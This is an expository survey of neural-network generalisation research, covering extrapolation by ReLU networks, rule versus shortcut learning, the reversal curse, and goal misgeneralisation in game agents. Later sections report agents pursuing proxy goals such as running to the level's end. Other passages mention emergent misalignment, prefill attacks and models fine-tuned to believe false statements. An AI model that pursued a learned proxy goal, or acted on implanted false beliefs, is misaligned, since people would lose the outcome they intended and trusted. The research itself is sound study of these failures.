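Many neural networks use units called ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. When such a network takes a single number as input, the graph of its output is made of connected straight lines. In a network with one hidden layer, each unit adds at most one bend. Training places the bends where the data curve. Beyond the last bend, the output continues in a straight line forever.

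Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained small networks on *x*² for *x* between −3 and 3. The slope of *x*² at 3 is 6, so past 3 a ReLU network continues roughly along the line 6*x* − 9. This line gives 27 instead of 36 at *x* = 6, and 591 instead of 10,000 at *x* = 100. A network of sigmoid units, whose outputs level off, flattened out near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. GELU units, common in language models, are each flat on one side and straight on the other. Of 15 GELU networks, 14 diverged in both directions because they combined units facing each way.

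Rocha and colleagues argue that a ReLU network extrapolates correctly only when the true function consists of straight pieces and all its bends lie within the training range. More units or more data from the same range would not remove this limit. A ReLU network trained on |*x*| over an interval around zero continues the function almost perfectly outside it. The network could also represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but if the data cover only three of them, training provides no information about where the other forty-seven belong.

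Layer normalisation, a common component that rescales the activity in a layer to a fixed average and spread, can stop the outputs from growing. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved that one such layer keeps the expected output of an infinitely wide trained network within limits, however extreme the input. Without it, some training sets lead to unlimited outputs. In their experiments with ordinary networks, the outputs continued the local trend without the layer but soon levelled off with it. When they trained networks to predict a structural property of proteins and tested them on larger proteins than any in training, those with layer normalisation explained about 50% of the variation, compared with 31% for those without. The two were nearly equal on proteins of familiar size.

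Normalisation alone does not explain the drift that Kang and colleagues saw, because they found the same weakening of activity in networks without it. Rocha and colleagues list normalisation among the reasons, along with high-dimensional inputs and the 100% limit on a classifier's probabilities. That limit does little to prevent high confidence, since a classifier converts a gap of only 10 between two scores into a probability of 99.995%. Rocha and colleagues themselves cite a proof that ReLU classifiers can become arbitrarily confident far from the data.

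A better explanation is that the two groups' test inputs differed from the training data in different ways. A blurred face is unlike the training faces, but its pixel values stay within the usual range. In the one-number experiments the input itself grows, and on a straight piece of the network's function, the output grows with it. The theory in both papers fits this explanation. Kang and colleagues derive the weakening only for inputs of limited size. Ziomek and colleagues note that with very many input dimensions, a network may be almost constant on inputs of moderate size, even though most of those inputs are unlike the training data.

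### What the training range cannot settle

In both patterns, the network's design determines much of what happens outside the training range, because the data don't. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, show this with sin(*x*). They trained a network with five hidden layers on values of *x* between −π and π and tested it from π to 3π. Its error, as a share of the average size of the true values, was 0.3% inside the training range and 155.9% outside. The best constant here is zero, the mean of the sine over the training range. Always answering zero would give an error of 100%, so the network did worse than the constant outside the training range.

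A wave is also only one of the functions that fit the data. Another is the polynomial

*x* − *x*³/3! + *x*⁵/5! − *x*⁷/7! + *x*⁹/9!

At *x* = π, the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 0.007, and the two are even closer over most of the training range. At 3π, the sine is 0 again, but the polynomial is about 796. When Aguilar and colleagues trained the same network on the polynomial instead of the sine, its output beyond the training range was nearly the same as before, with an error of 154.3% measured against the sine.

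Like the two rules for wolves and huskies, these functions fit the same data, but here the researchers can calculate how hard it is to tell them apart. Suppose two functions differ by ε on average (as a root mean square) over the training range, and the data consist of *n* points with random noise of standard deviation σ. Whatever method someone uses to pick the true function, its chance of success in the less favourable of the two cases is at most

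Φ(√*n* · ε / 2σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With ε = 0.01 and σ = 0.5, a hundred points give a chance of at most 54%, hardly better than a coin toss. Ten thousand points raise the limit to 84%.

More data can therefore rule out a particular alternative, and without noise the sine and the polynomial are distinguishable in principle. But no amount of data from between −π and π can rule out every alternative. For example, a function that equals the sine up to *x* = 4 and then turns sharply upwards would fit all of it. Anyone who extrapolates has to assume something about the function, such as that it repeats.

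Chance also affects how networks generalise. Müller, Hollmann and Hutter (2024), in *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations*, trained 100 small networks to output 0 for the input 0 and 1 for the input 1. All the networks learned this, but their predictions for inputs between 0 and 1 varied widely with the random seed. Adding slight noise to the training inputs, which spread them over a wider range, made the networks' predictions much more consistent.

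A few observations from just outside the training range can help choose between models. Aguilar and colleagues compared four candidate models of the sine data, including a periodic one and two polynomials. Cross-validation, which tests each candidate on held-out points from the same range, selected the periodic model in 81.3% of 300 trials. Testing on a narrow strip beyond the range selected it in every trial. This test only rules out models that diverge from the sine within the strip, so it would not rule out the function that turns upwards at 4 if the strip ended before 4.

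### Changing the inputs

A designer can also supply the missing assumption through the form of the input. Aguilar and colleagues gave the same network the pair (sin *x*, cos *x*) instead of *x*. They did the same with TabPFN, an already trained model for tables of data, without changing its parameters:

| Model | Input | Error inside the range | Error outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | *x* | 0.3% | 155.9% |
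| Trained network | sin *x*, cos *x* | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| TabPFN | *x* | 0.2% | 226.2% |
| TabPFN | sin *x*, cos *x* | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The pair (cos *x*, sin *x*) traces a circle, and *x* + 2π maps to the same point as *x*. Every test input therefore maps to a point on the circle that the training data already covered. Training error doesn't reveal the difference between the two versions of the network.

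The task in this example is very easy because one of the new inputs is the answer. *Extrapolation of Periodic Functions Using Binary Encoding of Continuous Numerical Values* (2025) reports a fairer test. Ordinary networks could continue sine, triangle, sawtooth and square waves when the input was written as binary digits, but not when it was a plain number. This method worked only if the training data covered more than half of the scale, presumably because the first binary digit otherwise never changes in the training data.

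A slightly wrong assumption can look better than the right one during training. In a larger periodic task, Aguilar and colleagues used features with a frequency 10% too low. Inside the training range, the error was 0.004, half that of the correct features, but outside the range it was 0.258, compared with 0.008 for the correct features. Even correct features may not be enough for a network to extrapolate well. To predict the orbital periods of distant planets from those close to their stars, the researchers used logarithms, which turn Kepler's third law into a straight line. Linear regression on the logarithms had an error of 3.8% on the distant planets, while a neural network with the same logarithms had an error of 60.9% because nothing made it continue the line.

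The same approach can work for images. A network that learned to recognise tumours in tissue samples from three hospitals did much worse on samples from another hospital, which stained its tissue differently. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.998 on the familiar hospitals and 0.754 on the new one. Converting every image to a common stain raised the score on the new hospital to 0.984.

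### When a constant answer is safe

A network that reverts to a constant can be useful if the constant leads to a cautious action. Kang and colleagues built an image classifier that could abstain. It received a reward of 1 for a correct category, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. They trained it with squared error to predict the reward for each option, and it chose the option with the highest prediction.

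With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −4 for a wrong one, always naming the same one of ten equally common categories earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 on average. The best constant prediction of reward is therefore −3.5 for every category and 0 for abstaining. As the images became noisier, the reward predictor's outputs moved towards these values and it abstained more often, although it had never trained on noisy images. The same happened on three other datasets. An ordinary classifier never abstained, and it earned less than the reward predictor by a margin that grew with the shift.

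This comparison favours the reward predictor, because the ordinary classifier had no rule for abstaining. If the probability of a category is *p*, naming it earns an average reward of *p* − 4(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* is above 80%. An ordinary classifier with an 80% threshold would also abstain once its probabilities drifted towards 10% each.

The method becomes dangerous when one category dominates the training data. By the same formula, categories in proportions of 50, 30 and 20% have constant rewards of −1.5, −2.5 and −3, so the system still abstains. But if 95% of the training scans in a medical dataset are healthy, the constant reward for "healthy" is 0.75, and a system that drifts to its constant would call every unfamiliar scan healthy.

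A bounded prediction can also be unsafe, because its error can look plausible. *A Critical Assessment of PINNs and Operator Learning for Geotechnical Engineering* (2025) trained networks on two years of measurements of how far the ground sank under a load, then had them predict the next eight years. All fitted the first two years to within about 3 mm. The ReLU network predicted that the ground would keep sinking at a constant rate, and its typical error was 104 mm. Networks with units that level off had a typical error of 32 mm, but their predictions flattened too early. An engineer would probably notice that ground can't sink at a constant rate for ever, but might well accept a plateau. Rocha and colleagues similarly consider constant predictions in the middle of the normal range more dangerous in some respects than obvious divergence.

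Designers can sometimes choose the default answer. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) found that when a language model is asked a question beyond its knowledge, its false answers resemble the fine-tuning responses to questions that were also beyond its knowledge. If those responses are confident biographies, the model is likely to make up another biography. Replacing them with "I don't know" makes the model more likely to give that answer to new unfamiliar questions.

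## Language models choosing between a rule and a surface pattern

A sentence can be new to a language model even when every word is familiar. How the model handles it depends partly on whether, in training, the model learned a rule about how words relate to each other or only associations with particular words. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained networks from scratch on a puzzle that let the researchers control how reliable such associations were.

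### A rule and a shortcut for the same puzzle

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each puzzle had five tokens. The first three followed one of two patterns, ABA or ABB, and the last two began a second example of the same pattern, which the network had to complete. After "pear saw saw plum axe", the answer is "axe", because the first example repeats its second token. After "pear saw pear plum axe", it is "plum". The real tokens were meaningless labels such as "tok13".

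Li and Webb then tied some tokens to a single role, so that each appeared in training only as A or only as B. They tied 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the vocabulary. If every token is tied, say with fruits always in role A and tools always in role B, a network can learn a shortcut instead of comparing tokens. It can answer with the fourth token when the third is a fruit, and with the fifth when the third is a tool. To detect such shortcuts, Li and Webb swapped the roles of the tied tokens in a separate test.

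| | Input | Answer by the rule | Answer by the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, ABA | pear saw pear plum axe | plum | plum |
| Training, ABB | pear saw saw plum axe | axe | axe |
| Roles swapped, ABA | saw pear saw axe plum | axe | **plum** |
| Roles swapped, ABB | saw pear pear axe plum | plum | **axe** |

On new puzzles of the familiar kind, accuracy was close to 100% however many tokens were tied. On puzzles with swapped roles, accuracy depended on the size of the vocabulary. Networks trained on a vocabulary of 100 tokens did well if none were tied, got worse as the tied share grew, and failed when all were tied. Networks trained on a much larger vocabulary did well whatever share was tied. One type of network, trained on 10,000 tokens, made no errors on the swapped puzzles even when every token was tied.

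The likely reason is that the shortcut requires more memorisation as the vocabulary grows. A network has to memorise 100 associations for 100 tokens and 10,000 for 10,000 tokens, while comparing the third token with the first two takes the same operation for any vocabulary. Image classifiers neglected shape when texture was a perfectly reliable cue, but a perfectly reliable token cue did not make networks neglect the rule once the cue consisted of thousands of separate associations.

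The swapped test does not rule out every shortcut. A network could get all four rows of the table right without checking whether any two tokens are identical, by choosing whichever of the last two tokens is the same kind of thing as the third token.

### Evidence from inside the networks

Li and Webb therefore also looked for the rule in the networks' internal activity. In a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, components called attention heads pass information between tokens. Three heads in one early layer linked the third token to whichever earlier token matched it. Their output was similar for all puzzles with the same rule, whatever the tokens were.

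To test whether the network used this information, the researchers recorded its average activity at the third token in ABA puzzles and in ABB puzzles. Then, in a new ABA puzzle, they subtracted the ABA average from the activity at the third token and added the ABB average, without changing the tokens. If the network represents the rule separately from the tokens, it should now give the ABB answer. The flip rate is the share of puzzles in which it does.

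| What varied | Flip rate with the least varied data | Flip rate with the most varied data |
|---|---|---|
| Tied tokens | near 0% (all tied) | 98% (none tied) |
| Vocabulary | 0% (50 tokens) | close to 100% (500 or more) |
| Rules, with 100 tokens | 5% (two rules) | 95% (ten rules) |
| Distinct training puzzles | near 0% (200) | 100% (100,000 or more) |

The networks trained on only 200 puzzles never learned to solve new ones, so their low flip rate is unsurprising. The networks with small vocabularies are more informative because they solved new puzzles well and still had almost no flips. When Li and Webb kept training these networks long after the networks had mastered the task, the flip rate rose sharply. A network can therefore move from a statistical solution to a rule while its accuracy stays the same.

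A smaller network skipped the statistical stage. On the 50-token version, a network with half a million parameters had a flip rate of 96% as soon as it solved the task, while one with 86 million had 0%. Li and Webb suggest that the smaller one lacked the capacity for the shortcut. The type of architecture mattered much less. A plain network without attention reached a flip rate of 100% in all five training runs, although it took about twice as long as a transformer to learn the task.

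These were small networks on an artificial task, but variety also helped a pretrained language model. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to treat any statement inside a special tag as something it already knew. They trained it on many false statements, with a few hundred documents for each. Every document followed a tag containing its statement and took that statement for granted. When the tag held new false statements, the share of answers that relied on them without mentioning the prompt rose from 9% in the original model to 65% after training on 100 statements and 86% after 10,000. These new statements came from the same generator as the training ones, and the effect was smaller on statements from two public datasets. The model also abandoned the false statements more easily when challenged than models trained directly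 on a single false fact.

### Naming a city that the training data never named

A language model can use what it knew before fine-tuning to infer a rule that the new data only imply. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between known cities and a city labelled, for example, "City 50337". No training example gave the labelled city's real name, and every known city was at least 2,000 km away from it. When asked what City 50337 was, the model gave the right answer, such as Paris, 56% of the time on average. It also gave an average probability of 57% to the right answer when choosing a typical local food over those of neighbouring countries.

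Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning. The model combines information from many training examples without having any of them in the prompt or writing out its reasoning. The same study also gave random names to 19 arithmetic functions. Each training example showed a function's output for a single input. For the function that divides by three and rounds down, for example, an input of 19 gives 6. After training, the model could write correct definitions of most of the simple functions, but it did poorly on more complex ones.

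Knowing the city's name helped the model more with some tasks than with others. Its estimates of distances to faraway cities were off by 283 km on average, but its errors were larger for cities within 2,000 km of the hidden city. The researchers suspect it had trouble producing distances shorter than those in training. It could answer questions about food, which never came up in fine-tuning, but did badly on a slightly changed version of the task it had practised.

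Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, investigated how this works in Gemma 3 12B. Fine-tuning a single layer amounted to adding almost the same direction to the model's activity for every input. Leaving the model unchanged and training only a vector, a fixed list of numbers, to add to its activity at the code name also enabled it to identify hidden functions and cities. The researchers propose that the model already represents the concept and that training finds a vector that steers activity towards it.

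It is less clear how the vector does this. The learned vectors were very unlike the obvious candidate, the difference between the model's activity on the real name and on the code name, and repeated training runs produced different vectors. Fine-tuning all the layers mostly failed to teach the model what the code names stood for, probably because the model overfitted the training examples. So a model that already has a concept can generalise in this way, but won't necessarily do so.

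### Facts that work in only one direction

Language models can fail completely at a much simpler inference: reversing a fact they have learned. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is Uriah Hawthorne. When the training sentences gave the description first, the model named the right person from the description 96.7% of the time, but gave the right description from the name only 0.1% of the time. When they gave the name first, it was right 50.0% of the time in the trained direction and 0.0% in reverse, where it assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random one.

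Paraphrasing each fact 30 times did not help, nor did adding other facts in both orders. Yet models could easily reverse a fact that was in the prompt, so the problem was not a lack of logic. GPT-4 showed a similar gap for real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given a parent it had correctly named, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time.

*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) shows the limits of variety more clearly. One of its datasets contained 40,000 statements, and only 200 facts lacked their reverse. A model trained in the usual way, by predicting the next token, still got almost none of those 200 reversals right. In such training, "A is B" teaches the model to produce B after A, but not A after B.

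Training a model to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides raised accuracy on the missing reversals to 100%, but accuracy fell back to zero if the researchers never hid A. Even the successful models seemed to store the two directions separately, since their internal activity for a fact was very different from that for its reverse, and a simple classifier could not reliably link the two. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports a remedy for ordinary next-token models that changes only the training data.

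The gap is much smaller in current models, at least for real facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. GPT-5 correctly answered 82.9% of questions in the original direction and 74% in reverse, counting only facts it could complete in their original context. Letting it reason first reduced the difference from 9 percentage points to 2. With multiple-choice answers, reverse questions were no harder for any of the models. The researchers conclude that the models have learned the link in both directions but often fail to retrieve it. However, many of these facts have probably appeared in both orders somewhere in the training data, so the results don't show whether ordinary training now enables a model to reverse a fact it has only seen one way round.

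For the hidden functions, GPT-3.5's training examples always gave the input before the output, but the model could also work back from an output to the input. *Connecting the Dots* plausibly suggests that the model can recognise a familiar function, which it has already learned to invert. It has no comparable prior learning about an invented composer.

### Questions with a "not" in them

Negated questions also test whether a model responds to a learned association or to the meaning of the whole sentence. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) took questions that models had answered correctly, such as "What is the capital of Spain?", and inserted a "not". Any city except Madrid would then be correct, but the eight models repeated their original answer in 37% to 71% of cases. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in about 40% and GPT-5.6 Luna in 52%. Some of these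 answers may reflect a sensible guess that the question contains a typing error.

The researchers' analysis of the models' activity suggests a further reason. A "not" weakens the retrieval of "Madrid" and strengthens a favoured alternative from the same category, such as "Paris". This process fails when the original association is too strong or when the favoured alternative is itself the answer to avoid. Consistent with this, the models repeated their original answer more often when they had been more confident in it. The experiment tested negation in prompts, and a model could respond differently to training documents that deny a claim.

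### Mode-hopping during pre-training

Li and Webb's small networks moved from statistics to a rule as training went on, but large models can switch back and forth between the two. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested successive checkpoints, or saved versions, of the open models OLMo3 and Apertus from pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. They found sudden switches, which they call mode-hopping.

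In one test, the prompt contains a series of solved sums whose answers happen to be 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a new sum. If the last answer was 3 and the new sum is 68 − 60, a model that continues the series answers 4, and one that subtracts answers 8. OLMo3-32B got 81% of such sums right after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, none after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

Five other tests also used misleading surface patterns. They included film reviews with positive and negative labels swapped, riddles with an obvious but wrong answer, and true statements that sound false. In another test, the prompt listed about 90 biographical details of Hitler without naming him. From 2 trillion training tokens onwards, OLMo3-32B identified him about 90% of the time. But its accuracy on questions that required a further step, such as who his doctor was, varied between 20% and 95% from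 one checkpoint to the next.

Ordinary benchmark scores stayed stable over the same period. The swings also appeared in the probabilities that the models gave to right and wrong answers, so all-or-nothing scoring does not fully explain them. One extra training step hardly changed the results, and averaging five checkpoints reduced the swings without removing them. Wen and colleagues suspect that general and shallow mechanisms compete for limited space in the network, and that the most recent training data determine which prevails. In a small experiment, they continued training on data chosen for how it had earlier affected the model's answers to the sums, and could keep the model either subtracting or continuing the series.

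How well a checkpoint generalises on one task mostly doesn't predict how well it generalises on others, so the word "mode" can be misleading. Even between two sets of film reviews with swapped labels, the correlation between checkpoints' results was only 0.43. Between judging sentiment and identifying topics, it was near zero. Larger models were more consistent.

Mode-hopping also affects fine-tuning. When Wen and colleagues fine-tuned successive checkpoints on the hidden functions and cities, the ability to name them appeared and disappeared from checkpoint to checkpoint. They also fine-tuned checkpoints on code with security flaws, which can make a model give harmful answers in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. The same data made some checkpoints more likely to choose misaligned answers and others slightly less likely. Testing a single checkpoint can therefore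 give a misleading picture of a fine-tuning dataset's effects.

The low-compute tests were somewhat predictive of how checkpoints performed after further training. Wen and colleagues compared a checkpoint at 4.5 trillion tokens that did well on the tests with one at 4.9 trillion that did badly. After identical training on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on a set of graduate-level science questions and the later one 29.8%. After general fine-tuning, the earlier one was also more robust to attacks that supply the opening words of a harmful answer (53% against 21%).

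General measures of a network's complexity were much less useful, although many researchers expect simpler solutions to generalise better. The measures' average correlations with performance ranged from 0.35 to 0.56, even when the researchers chose the best layer for each measure after seeing the results. Random numbers reached 0.4 when the researchers chose the best layer in the same way.

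## Game-playing agents that kept their skills and pursued the wrong goal

A game-playing agent takes hundreds of actions, whereas a classifier or language model often gives a single answer, so an observer can check separately how well the agent plays and what goal it pursues. Langosco and colleagues used such agents for the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation in deep reinforcement learning. They adapted games from Procgen, a benchmark that generates levels by algorithm so that agents can't rely on memorised sequences of moves. The agents saw each game as pixels and typically trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps.

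### A coin at the end of every level

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns 10 points, the only reward, and ends the episode. In training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. In the test levels, the researchers put it in a random place that the agent could reach. The agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and went on to the right end.

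An agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes run into it, so the researchers worked out how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. Their agent hit the visible coin more often, which means the coin may have had some influence. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and found nearly identical rewards whether the coin was visible or not. In another rerun, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. Even that small gap could come from skill at avoiding monsters and lava. An agent could therefore get the coin in almost 60% of levels while hardly responding to it.

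When 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent missed the coin and ran to the end much less often, and more variety helped further. With 100,000 training levels, 2% is 2,000 levels in which running past the coin earns nothing. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) later tested smaller percentages in other environments.

The researchers had published an early version of these results as a forum post, jbkjr and Langosco (2021), *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*. One reader, Adam Shimi, noticed in its chart that agents died or got stuck more often as the share of randomly placed coins grew. Shimi suggested that the agents had learned that going right was not enough, but weren't yet competent at anything more complicated.

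Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position only within the rightmost 20% of each training level, and their agent then found coins anywhere in a level, so training didn't have to cover every possible position.

### Cheese, gems and keys

In a second game, Maze, the agent is a mouse that has to find a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When Langosco and colleagues moved it, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained more agents with the cheese placed at random in a corner region, which they enlarged from one square to 16 squares across. Performance on fully random mazes improved as the region grew, but the agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. One likely reason is that, when the region is small, an agent can still do well by heading for the corner first and looking for the cheese only when it gets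 close.

In another version of Maze, the target was a yellow diagonal line in a random place, so no location could serve as a proxy. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. In the 2021 version, an agent trained on a yellow gem almost always preferred a yellow star to a red gem. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) traced an apparent preference of this kind to the colour channel the network happened to use. These results count as misgeneralisation only if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow things, and the training reward was the same for either goal.

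In the last game, Keys and Chests, collecting keys is a proxy that helps with the intended goal of opening chests. The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, such as 10 chests and 5 keys, so every key was worth collecting. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests, such as 10 keys and 5 chests, so half of the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys in the inventory display at the top of the screen.

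Collecting surplus keys delays the reward. The training algorithm multiplied future rewards by 0.999 for each step of delay, so a chest opened 100 steps later was worth about 10% less. Langosco and colleagues describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. Shimi thought "collect all the keys and then open all the chests" might also fit. The two descriptions differ on what an agent would do once it has every key, and the inventory episodes fit the first better.

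### Two proxies in one agent

All these agents were trained with PPO, an algorithm that uses an actor and a critic. The actor chooses the actions. The critic estimates how much reward will follow from the current situation, and its estimates help to train the actor. If the critic predicts 6 points before a jump to the right and 7 after it, the jump gets credit for roughly 1 point, and training makes it more likely in similar situations. The actor does not use the critic when it plays.

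Langosco and colleagues tested the CoinRun critic on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. Maps of the pixels that influenced the estimates highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. The critic seemed to have learned the proxy "reach the wall".

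To test whether the actor had learned the same proxy as the critic, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The actor went through the wall and continued right in all 114 cases in which it got that far. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, so an agent that followed it would have stopped there or gone back. The actor had learned "move right". In training, a solid wall had always stopped the agent, so the two proxies had never led to different actions.

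An earlier study, *Understanding RL Vision*, had found that a CoinRun critic seemed to value the coin. When jbkjr and Langosco put that study's published agent in levels with a moved coin, it ignored the coin too. Using the study's tools on these levels, they generally found no positive value attributed to the coin. Jacob Hilton, a co-author of the earlier study, agreed in a comment that the agent was trying to reach the end of the level. But he noted that the model had trained on a slightly different version of the game, which made the test levels even less familiar than intended. The analysis might also have missed a weak response to the coin, because it used the modified levels to choose which patterns of activity to examine.

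*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect actors and critics to differ. Its example is a hypothetical agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. The agent only needs to know whether the current part is defective to act correctly, but knowing how many parts are left also helps it predict future reward. In Procgen agents, giving the actor and critic separate networks reduced the actor's information about which training level it was in by 20% and increased the critic's by 35%. The actor and critic shared most of one network in Langosco and colleagues' agents, so these results don't directly explain the mismatch between them, but they suggest that correcting a critic's proxy may not be enough to correct the actor's.

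### Measuring whether an agent has a goal

The definition by Langosco and colleagues depends on whether the behaviour is better explained as that of an agent or a device. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) had developed this comparison on a small grid in *Agents and Devices*. Their agent has a goal and makes a best move towards it with probability 1 − ε, and any other move with probability ε. Since ε is unknown, the method averages over all values from 0 to 1. The device has no goal and reacts only to the square ahead and its own last move. For the device, the method averages over all possible rules for reacting.

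Suppose a system moves ten steps to the right along an empty, dead-end corridor and finishes on a bare square at the end. If that square is the agent's goal, every move was the best one, and the path has probability

∫ (1 − ε)¹⁰ dε = 1/11, taken from ε = 0 to ε = 1

The device is in the same situation at every step, with an empty square ahead and a last move to the right. All four moves start out equally likely, and each move to the right makes the next one more likely:

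1/4 × 2/5 × 3/6 × … × 10/13 = 1/286

The probability that an agent would take this path also has to include the chance that it had this goal. With four equally likely goals, that probability is about 1/44. If agents and devices are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the system is an agent is then 87%. With 400 equally likely goals, the probability of the path falls to about 1/4,400, and the probability that the system is an agent falls to 6%. The behaviour is the same in both cases, so the conclusion drawn from a short path can depend entirely on the list of possible goals. A longer path provides more evidence, as does a winding one, which a simple rule for reacting explains less well.

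In the tests by Orseau and colleagues, the method classed a direct path to a balloon as the behaviour of an agent, and running in circles and following walls as the behaviour of devices. It gave a walk of 100 random steps a 0.08 probability of coming from an agent. When another system headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one, only a version of the method that allowed goals to change along the way classed it as an agent.

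Langosco and colleagues applied the method to four kinds of path on a 20 × 20 grid. The two middle columns below give −log of the path's probability, so a lower number means a better explanation.

| Behaviour | As an agent | As a device | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
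| Wanders at random from a new start | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The second row shows the misgeneralising policy. Its gap of 15.9 means its paths are about eight million times more likely for an agent than for a device. The third row shows the capability failure, which neither explanation fits well, though the device explanation fits slightly better.

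The measure clearly separates the two failures here, but the test was easy. The researchers scripted all the paths instead of taking them from trained networks. The misgeneralising policy, for example, always took the shortest path to the old goal. The candidate goals were the squares of the grid, so the right explanation was certain to be among them.

In CoinRun, a list of candidate goals would have to include coins, walls, directions and countless combinations of them. Each goal would need a prior probability and a calculation of how an agent would pursue it. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior is hard to define and that the computation quickly becomes intractable in complex environments. They therefore base their conclusions about CoinRun and the other games on how the agents played.

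MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, proposed a measure that can test a single suspected goal without a prior over all the others. It compares how well the goal predicts a system's actions with how well random choice does. The prediction can assume any level of competence at pursuing the goal, and the measure uses the level that predicts best. In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and cheese is equally likely to be on either side. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores log 2, or 0.69, while one that goes to it 80% of the time scores 0.19.

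The same arithmetic can show goal misgeneralisation. A mouse that trained with the cheese always on the right might go right every time. In training, such a mouse scores 0.69 for both the goal "get the cheese" and the goal "go right". When the cheese is on either side equally often, the score for "go right" is still 0.69, but the score for "get the cheese" falls to zero, because knowing where the cheese is doesn't help predict which way the mouse will go.

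A simpler check works when researchers already suspect a particular proxy. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* also scored trained agents on a reward for the proxy goal that was not used in training. The agents' proxy reward was high when their true reward was low, which suggests that they had kept their skills and were pursuing the wrong goal.

### Failures that did not need a moved object

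Langosco and colleagues caused each failure by rearranging a game. The examples that Shah and colleagues collected have a wider range of causes. The sphere agent, which followed a misleading partner, failed because of a change in another player's behaviour. Nobody had designed that agent to show the problem.

Another agent pursued the wrong goal when the game ran longer than it had in training. The agent earned a point for each apple it collected and lost one whenever a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, which destroyed monsters on contact but earned no points. One version trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always around. In 200-step test episodes, it had often destroyed all the monsters early on, but it kept collecting shields and so collected fewer apples. Agents trained on 100-step or 200-step episodes, which had included time without monsters, collected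 shields no faster than a random agent once the monsters were gone.

The short-episode agent collected fewer shields and more apples than an agent that always preferred shields would have. Shah and colleagues therefore place it partway along a spectrum between "prefer shields when there are monsters" and "always prefer shields".

An agent's own progress can also change its environment. In a third game, an agent earned a point for each tree it cut down, and trees grew back faster when more of them were left. With *n* trees out of a maximum of ten, the chance of a new one at each step was

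0.3 × log(1 + *n*) / log(11), but never less than one in a million

The chance that a new tree grows is about 29% with nine trees standing and 9% with one, but only one in a million with none. The agent started out acting at random and rarely cut anything, so cutting faster always earned more reward. Once it could cut quickly, it cut down every tree in most copies of the game and earned almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. This case fits the definition of goal misgeneralisation less neatly than the others, because the failure counts only if the agent was capable of cutting sustainably. It's hard to tell whether the agent had the wrong goal or had not yet had a chance to learn to leave trees standing.

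Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt with ten worked dialogues about expressions such as *x* + *y* − 3. In each dialogue, the computer asked for the values of exactly two unknowns and then gave the answer. Gopher correctly handled new expressions with one or three unknowns. But when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it responded "What's 6?" and gave the answer only after the user replied. Its behaviour fitted the goal of asking at least one question before answering, even though the prompt included an instruction to give the value once all the variables were known. Because Gopher asked only one question when there was one unknown, it was not just copying the format of the examples.

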